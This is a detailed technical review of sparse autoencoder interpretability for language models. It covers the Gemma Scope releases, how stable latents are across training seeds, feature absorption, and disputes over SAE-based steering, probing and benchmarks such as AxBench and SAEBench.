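L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. In the second, ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of nonzero latents, called the L0, and λ is the penalty for each one. Using one more latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ, so a higher λ gives sparser and less accurate reconstructions.

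The experiments below also use two other designs. Older SAEs use a plain ReLU, which sets only negative numbers to zero, and an L1 penalty on the sum of the latents' values rather than on how many are nonzero. TopK SAEs have no penalty and keep the k largest values for each activation.

Lieberum and colleagues judge a finished SAE by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. They also warn that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) repeat the warning in almost the same words a year later in *Gemma Scope 2*.

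### Gemma Scope and its successor

A layer of a language model has an attention sublayer, which contains the attention heads, and a small feedforward network, or MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running vector called the residual stream. Gemma Scope has SAEs for the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream at every layer of two Gemma 2 models. The main release contains over 400 SAEs with more than 30 million latents in total, although many of the latents probably overlap. Including versions with different levels of sparsity, there are over 2,000 SAEs.

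Few groups could have made this themselves. Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth as much computation as it took to train GPT-3, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters for the December 2025 release.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, three layers of 27B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
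| Chat versions | 9B, at three layers | all five sizes |
| Latents per SAE, at every layer | 16k and 65k (2B); 16k and 131k (9B) | 16k and 262k |
| Widest SAEs | 1 million latents, at three layers of 2B and 9B | 1 million latents, at four layers of every model |
| Transcoders | one set, for 2B | every layer of every model |

A *transcoder* has the same parts as an SAE, but it takes the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, y, so the error term in its loss is ‖y − ŷ‖² instead of ‖x − x̂‖². An SAE describes what an activation contains at one point, whereas a transcoder gives a sparse approximation of a step in the computation. Transcoders are useful for tracing circuits because the direct connections between latents in different transcoders are linear when the attention patterns are held fixed. Many of the new transcoders also have a *skip connection*, a matrix that handles the linear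 part of the MLP's computation so that the latents need only describe the rest. Gemma Scope 2 also includes crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders, which each cover several layers at once, though the cross-layer transcoders exist only for the 270M and 1B models.

McDougall and colleagues also changed the training, penalising departures from a target number of active latents and adding a penalty that eliminated latents active on more than 10% of tokens. They used *Matryoshka* training too, which orders the latents and requires the early part of the list to reconstruct the activation by itself, then a longer part, and so on up to the full list. This pushes general concepts towards the front.

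The SAEs for the chat models started from those for the corresponding base models and were then trained further on conversations. This saves time and keeps the two sets comparable, but a latent found in both may be there partly because of the shared starting point.

Other groups have released similar sets, such as Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tested how well the published descriptions of latents hold up across languages, scripts and rewordings. It used Gemma Scope 2 for the main experiments, then repeated them at other widths and sparsity levels, and with Llama Scope. The overall pattern held each time, which is good evidence that it didn't depend on one dictionary.

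### How a paper can cite a latent

SAELens, a software library, loads a dictionary from two strings. Google's model card, *Gemma Scope 2*, gives the example of release `gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post` and SAE `layer_12_width_16k_l0_small`. Together, the two strings should identify the model, site, layer, number of latents and sparsity level. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, adds the latent's number to this address. On its *Gemma-2-9B* page, a reader selects a model and a dictionary and then enters the number. The page lists a later set of Matryoshka SAEs by David Chanin alongside Gemma Scope, so latent 500 of one set has a different address from latent 500 of the other. Neuronpedia's page for a single dictionary, *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, includes that dictionary's evaluation results.

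Each latent in a released dictionary has a number, so researchers can specify which one they studied. Anyone can then look at the text that activates that latent, or load the parameters and rerun the experiment.

The address has to be complete, however. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* labels one example "Layer 53, feature 50705" of the 27B chat model. According to McDougall and colleagues' list, that layer has twelve residual-stream SAEs, covering four widths and three sparsity levels, and nine of them are wide enough to have a latent with that number. Further down, the announcement narrows the choice to 262k latents and medium sparsity, but also attributes the examples to the 270M model, which is too shallow to have a layer 53.

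The model card has similar errors. The card for the 4B chat model describes one folder as containing SAEs for the 270M base model. Its loading example uses layer 12, which is not one of the four layers listed for that folder's set in the 4B model (9, 17, 22 and 29). Both errors look like leftovers from the 270M card. The sparsity labels are also inconsistent, with the top level covering 60 to 150 active latents on the card and 90 to 150 in the announcement. A configuration file stored with each SAE records the exact value, so authors can avoid this problem by quoting it.

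### Two exact descriptions of one activation

A stable address doesn't make a latent part of how the model works. To see why, take an activation with only two numbers, (3, 1). Dictionary A contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and dictionary B contains (1, 0) and (1/√2, 1/√2). All of these have length 1. Then

- with dictionary A, (3, 1) = 3·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1)
- with dictionary B, (3, 1) = 2·(1, 0) + √2·(1/√2, 1/√2)

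Both descriptions are exact and use two latents, so the loss is 2λ either way, and neither reconstruction nor sparsity favors one over the other. The direction (1, 0) is in both dictionaries, but its latent has the value 3 in A and 2 in B. A latent with the same direction in two dictionaries can therefore take different values for the same input, depending on which other latents are used with it.

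An L1 penalty would favor dictionary B over dictionary A because B's values have a smaller sum, about 3.41 compared with 4. The smaller sum is no evidence that the model itself uses B's directions.

Other activations can also break the tie. Dictionary A describes (0, 1) with one latent, while B can't describe it exactly, because it would need a negative value and JumpReLU never produces one. B needs only one latent for (1, 1), while A needs two. Training therefore favors A or B depending on which activations are common. If all activations lie strictly between (1, 0) and (1, 1), the two dictionaries stay tied however much data there is.

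### Absorption and splitting

The case of (1, 1) also explains a defect called *feature absorption*, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. Suppose that (1, 0) represents "starts with the letter L" and (0, 1) represents "lion". Since "lion" starts with L, its activation is (1, 1). Dictionary A describes it with both latents, at a penalty of 2λ, while B uses one latent that covers the animal and the letter together, at a penalty of λ, so B has the lower loss. Paulo and Belrose (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that, as a result, the general latent may be inactive where anyone would expect it to apply.

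A researcher who found the general latent in B would see it respond to "lamp", "letter" and "lemon" and would reasonably label it "starts with L". But the latent would not respond to "lion", and a list of its strongest examples would not show this. Such a gap could matter a great deal in safety applications, because a latent that seems to track deception might not respond to a familiar type of deception that has its own latent.

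Two dictionaries can also disagree because one is larger. A single latent in a small SAE may correspond to several more specific ones in a wider SAE. Leask and colleagues (2025) argued from results like this that latents are not canonical units, meaning that an SAE doesn't recover one correct set of basic parts. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leask and colleagues found that latents vary with dictionary size. Paulo and Belrose describe another experiment by Leask and colleagues, in which a second SAE, trained on the latents of the first, broke them down into more specific ones. If latents can be subdivided in this way, nobody can say how many concepts a model has without first choosing a dictionary width.

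Two SAEs of the same width might still absorb the same words and split the same concepts, which Regnault's test can check. If they do, groups could at least correct for the absorption and splitting.

### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and processed the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile in the same order. The SAEs differed only in the seed that set their initial parameters.

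The latents of an SAE have no natural order, so the same direction could be number 12 in one run and number 30,000 in another. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with one in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine between the latents' directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. They did this once with encoder directions and once with decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

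By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%.

A match at a cosine of 0.7 is very unlikely to be an accident, even though the two directions can be about 45 degrees apart. In the two-number example, (0, 1) and (1/√2, 1/√2) have a cosine of 0.707 and would just count as the same. In a space of several hundred dimensions, however, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this by rotating one dictionary at random before comparing it with another, and no pair reached 0.7. They also found that matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90.

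Training more SAEs did not uncover a complete set of latents. Paulo and Belrose trained nine on Pythia 160M, and about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and another language model predicted its activity from a description with 86.5% accuracy. Its assigned partner in the other SAE (cosine similarity 0.10) responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Someone with only the second SAE might never have learned that the first latent existed.

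### Why the percentages differ

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated how often a similar one appeared in the other 95. They call a latent stable if it reappeared at least 95% of the time and unstable if at most 5%.

On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, so two SAEs picked at random would share about three quarters of their latents. But only 52% of latents were stable in the stricter sense. Both figures describe the same SAEs, so readers who don't check the definitions could draw quite different conclusions depending on which figure they compare with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. The choice of matching algorithm matters less, since both groups found that pairing each latent with its nearest neighbour gave almost the same result as the Hungarian algorithm.

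Stability also depends on the kind of SAE. In the table, explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reconstructs.

| SAE type (GPT-2, 16,384 latents) | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
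| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAEs agree best but reconstruct worst. This fits the two-number example, where descriptions that tied under the L0 penalty scored differently under an L1 penalty, though that may not be why the ReLU SAEs agree more. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK ones at the same sparsity. That difference helps explain why earlier studies, which used ReLU SAEs with fewer latents, reported that over 90% of latents in GPT-2 were shared between seeds.

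Both Gemma Scope releases use JumpReLU, so the 62% figure is probably the most relevant to them. But it comes from a much smaller model and an SAE only as wide as the narrowest in either release. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as the number of latents rises, and Google recommends the wider SAEs for most purposes.

For TopK SAEs, allowing more active latents also reduces agreement. Lim and colleagues trained three SAEs at each of three settings on Pythia 70M and counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. The share of stable latents was 64% with 64 active latents, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. At the 256 setting, most latents were hardly ever active, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable. The JumpReLU SAEs in Gerasimov and colleagues' study were much less sensitive, with 60% to 62% of latents stable as the number of active latents rose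 from 29 to 93.

Longer training helps only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training from 10 million tokens to 10 billion, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%. Gemma Scope's SAEs were trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, so there is little reason to think longer training would have removed the problem.

All three studies gave every run the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues note that this probably makes the latents easier to match. Two laboratories training SAEs independently on the same model would normally use different text as well as different seeds, so they should probably expect less agreement than the published percentages show.

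### What the unstable latents are

Low agreement would matter less if the unstable latents, those that fail to reappear, did little. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by removing latents from the reconstruction and measuring the damage. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the stable ones still did much more harm to both the reconstruction and the model's ability to predict text. Unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, against 11% for stable latents.

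As an explanation, they propose that two SAEs might find the same region of activation space but divide it up differently, just as dictionaries A and B contain different directions but cover the same plane. To test whether this could happen, they built artificial data from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, one run's unstable latents covered approximately the same region as another's.

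If this is right, two groups with different dictionaries could agree about the region while disagreeing about its latents. But the region is large in GPT-2. By the measure Gerasimov and colleagues use, the unstable latents spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones, so knowing that a latent belongs to the region tells us very little about it. They also say their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

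The finding that unstable latents matter little individually is more reassuring for someone who wants an overall account of the model than for someone looking for a rare behaviour. A latent for something the model seldom does would have almost no effect on average prediction, whether or not it was stable.

### Testing the released dictionaries themselves

Downloading the original Gemma Scope isn't enough to repeat these experiments, because Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all its SAEs started from the same random seed. An earlier study had found that latents in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 matched well, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that the shared seed was partly responsible.

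A user can compare two Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer that differ in width or sparsity. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) did this for a common kind of experiment, in which a researcher removes a latent at one token and records the effect. The choice of token depends on the dictionary. In two comparisons, latents matched by direction led to the same token only 42% and 35% of the time, and even almost identical latents often led to different tokens. Two papers could therefore use the same method on effectively the same latent and report different effects because they measured at different tokens.

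Gemma Scope 2 includes some repeated seeds. According to a note to McDougall and colleagues' list of SAEs, they exist for exactly one combination of width and sparsity in the SAEs and transcoders at four selected layers of each model, and in the dictionaries that cover several layers. The main collection, with two widths at every layer, has none. A group could therefore measure agreement at four depths in models from 270M to 27B parameters without training anything, but it could not use these files to learn how agreement changes with width or sparsity, both of which had large effects in TopK SAEs. No study published by October 2026 seems to have used the extra seeds, which is unfortunate because they offer the easiest available check on a dictionary that many people use.

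Any such check needs independent runs. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) retrained SAEs for PaliGemma 2, a model that processes images as well as text, with a different seed and data order. The average cosine between the two runs was 0.93, far better agreement than in the studies above. But the paper compared latents at the same index in each SAE, and over 99.5% of latents had their best match at their own index. If the two SAEs had started from unrelated random parameters, their latents would line up this way only by chance. Both runs therefore probably started from one existing dictionary, in which case the result shows that further training preserved it. High agreement between Gemma Scope 2's base and chat SAEs would need the same caution.

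### Good descriptions of a random model

Researchers often defend a latent by showing that it is interpretable. A language model reads examples of text that activate the latent, describes what they have in common, and uses that description to predict whether new examples will activate it. The score measures how accurate those predictions are. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores would be lower for a model that had learned nothing.

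They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B parameters and on several randomised versions of each. One version was Pythia's untrained checkpoint. In others, they replaced the trained parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation.

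In many settings, random models scored close to trained ones. Only the control scored near chance. The gap between random and trained models was clearer in small models such as Pythia 70M and narrowed in larger ones.

A random network still gives the same word a similar vector each time, so an SAE can find a latent for "Tuesday", and "the word Tuesday" describes it very well. Heap and colleagues found that latents in the random models usually responded to one token or a few. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. The interpretability score doesn't measure how abstract a latent is, so it can't show that the latent reflects anything the model has learned.

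When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, most of the latents that are stable across seeds disappeared, although the automatic descriptions still scored well. Comparing seeds can therefore expose a failure that the usual quality check, scoring the descriptions, misses.

### Making dictionaries agree

One response is to train SAEs so that different runs agree. Gerasimov and colleagues list several attempts, including tying each direction to examples in the data, training on text the model itself generated, and putting the latents in a fixed order. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) instead adds a penalty on the SAE's weights and measures the effect with Paulo and Belrose's matching procedure.

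Gerasimov and colleagues pool the latents from many runs, remove near-duplicates and keep the ones that reappear most often. After a little further training, the resulting SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and was more stable. But someone has to train all the source SAEs first. That was practical for GPT-2, but Gemma Scope took a great deal of compute even with only one seed.

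Matryoshka training mainly addresses absorption. The early latents have to reconstruct the activation without the later ones, so a "starts with L" latent still has to fire on "lion" even if a later latent specialises in that word. Google DeepMind says the technique resolves certain flaws in the original Gemma Scope. But less absorption doesn't by itself mean that two seeds will agree. The closest evidence is the HierarchicalTopK row in the table above, because those SAEs also have to reconstruct activations from shorter and longer lists of latents. They were more stable than plain TopK SAEs but reconstructed activations somewhat less accurately, and they are not the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2.

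Agreement between dictionaries is easy to produce artificially. Using one seed for everything guarantees it, and so would a training rule that always picked dictionary B over A, even with no evidence that the model uses B's directions. Low agreement shows that some latents are accidents of training, but high agreement is weaker evidence once someone has designed a method to raise it. Researchers then need a separate test, such as changing a latent's value and checking whether the model behaves as the latent's description predicts.

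It takes less compute to keep the dictionary as it is and estimate which of its latents would reappear with a new seed. Lim and colleagues predicted this from six statistics of a single run, such as how often a latent is active and how close its direction is to its neighbours. Given one stable and one unstable latent, their method ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. Ranking by frequency alone did so 61% of the time, although Song and colleagues (2026) had reported that frequency was strongly related to similarity across runs. The best single predictor was closeness to neighbours. Latents with closer neighbours were more likely to reappear, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected.

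The method worked almost as well on larger Pythia models as on the one it was fitted to. On GPT-2 small it reached 77% after the statistics were rescaled for the new model, but did worse than chance without rescaling. It was tested only on TopK SAEs with at most 16,384 latents, so it isn't yet ready to label Gemma Scope's latents as reliable or unreliable. The extra seeds in Gemma Scope 2 would be a good way to test whether it could be used for this.

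### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose don't conclude that SAEs are worthless. In the first version of their paper, Paulo and Belrose (2025) recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way of dividing activation space into categories, which can themselves be divided further. On this view, asking for the true dictionary is like asking for the true way to divide a country into regions. Different divisions suit different purposes, and people can work with any of them as long as they say which one they are using. (Whether SAEs are more useful than simpler methods is a separate dispute.)

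This is a good defence of some uses. If a latent suggests that a model recognises fraudulent emails, and changing the latent's value alters how the model responds to them, that result supports the claim whether or not another seed would have produced the same latent. A shared dictionary helps because a second group can load the same latent and repeat the experiment.

It doesn't support the more ambitious hope that SAEs would list everything a model represents, so that a safety researcher could check the list and confirm that it contained nothing dangerous. For that purpose a missing latent is a serious error, and each of Paulo and Belrose's nine SAEs contained many latents that the other eight lacked. If a group searches one released dictionary for a latent that tracks deception and finds none, the model may still represent deception in a form that an SAE trained from another seed would have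 captured.

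## Have released dictionaries let groups settle disputes?

Researchers can detect a concept in a model's activations, or steer the model's output towards one, without an SAE. With a hundred or so labelled examples, they can train a probe or calculate a direction from the activations, and often they can just ask the model. SAEs would be worth using for these tasks if they did them better. From early 2025 several groups tested this, mostly on Gemma 2 models with Gemma Scope. The groups disagreed, and because they shared a model and a set of latents, they should have been able to find out why.

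### Five hundred concepts per layer

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers of each. The team drew 500 concepts per layer from Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept came with a latent that supposedly represented it. For each concept they also built a training set of 144 examples, half with the concept and half without, and each set cost less than a cent to generate.

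One task was detection. A method reads the activations for a passage and gives the passage a score, and Wu and colleagues report the AUROC, the probability that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The other task was *steering*, which means changing the model's activations while it writes so that the concept appears in the text. A language model acting as judge rates each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

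score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero, so a method can't do well by making the model repeat one word.

The simplest competitor, difference in means, needs only subtraction:

w = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

To detect the concept, the researcher measures how far a new activation points along w. To steer, they add a multiple of w. LoRA instead fine-tunes the model by training small additional matrices. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both tasks. The detection column below shows averages over both models.

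| Method | Detection | Steering, 9B layer 20 | Steering, 9B layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | – | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, latent chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.186 | 0.143 |

The last two rows use the same dictionaries. Using the training examples to choose the latent raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the SAEs' deficit there came from bad labels. But a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914. Choosing latents this way made no difference to steering. Wu and colleagues accept that the labels partly explain the SAEs' poor results, since Neuronpedia's descriptions tend to name particular words and miss abstract concepts.

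### Latents that read and latents that write

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that the problem was the choice of latents. A label usually describes the text that activates a latent, which may have little to do with what the model writes when someone turns the latent up. For example, a latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 responds to the word "primary", but turning it up had no useful effect, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". Turning up a latent in layer 22 that promotes the word "hair" produced a readable sentence about a girl with messy hair, although the text that activates this latent did not match that word.

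They measure the second kind of effect with an *output score*. First they multiply the latent's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into word scores, which gives the 20 tokens that the latent most promotes. Then they run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with the latent turned up strongly, and look at whichever of those tokens now ranks highest. If it has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, they calculate

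P = (1 − r/V) × p

and the output score is P with the latent turned up minus P without. This takes a single pass through the model for each latent and no labelled data. Among latents sampled from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%. High output scores occurred mostly in later layers and seldom in the same latents that closely tracked their input, which would explain why choosing latents for detection did nothing for steering in AxBench.

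Arad and colleagues then reran AxBench's steering test on the 9B model, using the same 1,000 pairs of concept and latent.

| Steering with SAEs, Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

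They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. At layer 31, the filtered score is higher than ReFT-r1's 0.401. At layer 20, they report that it is 90.7% of the best method's score. That is correct if the best method is LoRA, at 0.602, but ReFT-r1 scored higher, at 0.630, which would make it 87%.

### Why the two sets of numbers don't compare

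The second row of that table should match the first, because nobody had filtered anything yet, but at layer 31 it is nearly three times as high. About three quarters of the total gain at that layer (0.247 of 0.330) appeared before the output score was used. At layer 20, the share was under a third.

Arad and colleagues noticed the gap and suggest that it comes from different instructions or an unstable judge. AxBench had not released the steering instructions it sampled, so they sampled their own. AxBench took its instructions only from AlpacaEval, whereas the rerun used AlpacaEval for concepts about code and two other collections for the rest. The judge also changed, from one of OpenAI's GPT-4o models to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

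A likelier explanation may be the order in which the ratings are averaged. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each response's three ratings and then averages those means. Arad and colleagues first average each rating over a concept's five test responses and then take the harmonic mean of the three averages. Suppose one response includes the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and another follows the instruction but leaves out the concept, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2. AxBench's method gives both responses a score of 0, so the concept also scores 0. Arad and colleagues' method gives average ratings of 1, 1 and 2, and a score of 3/(1 + 1 + 0.5), or 1.2. Averaging the ratings first never lowers the score, and it raises the score most when responses tend to include the concept or follow the instruction but not both, as happens with steering at high strengths. Nobody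 has published how much of the gap this explains.

The steering operation also differed. AxBench adds the latent's direction to the activation, while the rerun raises the latent and then replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which introduces reconstruction error. If anything, that error should lower the SAEs' scores, so it makes their higher scores harder to explain.

The filter also removes concepts from the test along with their latents, but the scores for LoRA and ReFT-r1 are copied from AxBench, where those methods were tested on every concept. The remaining concepts may be easy for any method, since a latent that strongly promotes particular words probably represents something concrete. Within the rerun, the judge, instructions and arithmetic stayed the same, so the finding that scores were highest with the strictest filter still stands. Showing that SAEs have caught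 up with fine-tuning would require scoring every method on the remaining concepts with one judge and one formula, which is possible because AxBench's concepts and training data are public.

### Better labels, and easier ones

A year later, Jørgensen and Hansen tested the labels themselves in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which they call a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They replaced Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions with tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts. They counted a latent as predicting a post's tags if it was active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. They then looked for pairs of latents and tags with few misses and few false alarms, discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best pairs from each forum.

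On the 9B model, with labels from several of the forums, steering reached about the level that AxBench had reported for LoRA, though prompting still did better. A control that steered with 100 random latents under their original Neuronpedia labels gave results largely consistent with AxBench's. This reply is more informative than the previous one because it reproduces the disputed result before changing the setup.

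It also conflicts with the previous reply about what matters. Dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference. When Jørgensen and Hansen gave their selected latents the old Neuronpedia labels, those latents still steered better than random ones, so both the choice of latent and the wording of its label seem to matter.

The comparison with LoRA has the same weakness as before, because LoRA's score comes from AxBench's concepts and not the new labels. Prompting also scored higher under the new labels, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understood the simpler labels better. LoRA might have improved as well. The pipeline also starts from a large dictionary and keeps the latents with the clearest matches, so it tests whether any latents steer well, whereas a user usually has a concept in mind and wants to know whether the dictionary has a good latent for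 it.

Researchers still disagree about how to select latents for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection (2026)* reports that, across several methods and tasks, taking the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best choice. It finds that latents resembling a trained probe's direction tend to steer about equally well, and suggests including those that a ranking leaves out. But training a probe to choose latents requires the labelling that an SAE was supposed to avoid.

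### Probing on 113 datasets

The argument about detection went differently, largely because one group tested much more broadly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. Co-authors Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda had also worked on Gemma Scope.

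For the SAE probes, they fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two answers. They also trained five kinds of classifier directly on the activations of Gemma 2 9B: logistic regression, logistic regression on compressed activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

With this many combinations, some SAE probe will do best on some dataset by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues guard against this by imitating someone who has to pick a method before seeing the test data. They choose the method that does best on validation data, record its test score, and repeat this without the SAE probes. If SAEs help, the average test score should be higher when the SAE probes are included.

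With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to do better in difficult conditions, where a ready-made set of concepts might make up for poor data. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer rare, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes produced no meaningful average gain in any of these conditions.

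The SAEs performed worse on unfamiliar data. On eight datasets where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, ordinary logistic regression usually generalised better. One dataset asked whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single latent detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. This is a concern for using a latent as a safety monitor, since users can easily switch languages.

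Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to explain why Anthropic researchers had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes. Anthropic had pooled each latent's highest value over the whole text, while their own probes used only the last token. When they pooled too, SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets instead of 2.2%. But Anthropic had also pooled its baseline this way, which suits latents but works badly on raw activations. With a baseline that learned which tokens to attend to, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. Kantamneni's team could not settle the question because Anthropic's result came from one dataset that they had no access to. That dataset may be among the few on which SAE probes win.

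One partial exception involved a latent that responds to ungrammatical text. It conflicted with many labels in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset, and often seemed to be right. Ordinary logistic regression had flagged the same kind of error, but the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

Positive results elsewhere often lack a comparison with classifiers trained on the raw activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on Gemma Scope latents to tell buggy code from its corrected version. These beat fine-tuned language models, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of up to 0.89. The only other baselines were classifiers based on word frequencies. A classifier trained on the raw activations might have done as well or better. The dataset also had only 90 bugs,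 a fifth of which were used for testing, so the 0.89 was measured on about 36 pieces of code, counting the buggy and corrected versions.

### SAEBench and its audit

These studies all test whether SAEs beat alternatives, but groups that design SAEs also need to compare designs with each other. They had mostly done this by measuring reconstruction accuracy at a given number of active latents. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether that was a good guide. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M, and scored them and several Gemma Scope SAEs on eight metrics.

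| Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Does the model still predict text well when it runs on the reconstruction? |
| Automated interpretability | Does a written description predict when a latent is active? |
| Sparse probing | Can one or a few latents identify a labelled concept? |
| Absorption | Does a general latent fail on words that have their own latent? |
| RAVEL | Can someone move Paris to Japan without changing its language from French? |
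| Unlearning | Can someone suppress knowledge of biology and leave other knowledge intact? |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Does removing some latents stop a classifier of professions from relying on gender? |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Does removing one class's latents damage only that class's probe? |

Loss recovered is the usual measure. If H₀ is the model's prediction loss with the activation set to zero, H* the loss with the reconstruction and H the original loss, then

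loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

With losses of 12, 2.2 and 2, for example, the SAE recovers 98%.

Better reconstruction often did not bring better scores on the other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations somewhat worse than the leading designs but did best on five of the eight metrics at typical sparsity levels. Google DeepMind later used Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2, which is consistent with this result. For most other designs, a larger dictionary improved reconstruction and descriptions but worsened absorption and SCR. However, Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage on SCR in Pythia 160M, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the small model's poor representation of the concepts tested.

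SAEBench soon became a de facto standard, and one of its contributors then audited it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the tests five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. He calculated that two single-run scores must differ by about 3.93 times the standard deviation of the five scores for the difference to be reliable. For TPP with 50 latents removed, the average score was 0.094 and the required difference was 0.083, so nearly any comparison would be noise. With 500 latents removed, scores on both TPP and SCR got worse as the SAEs trained for longer.

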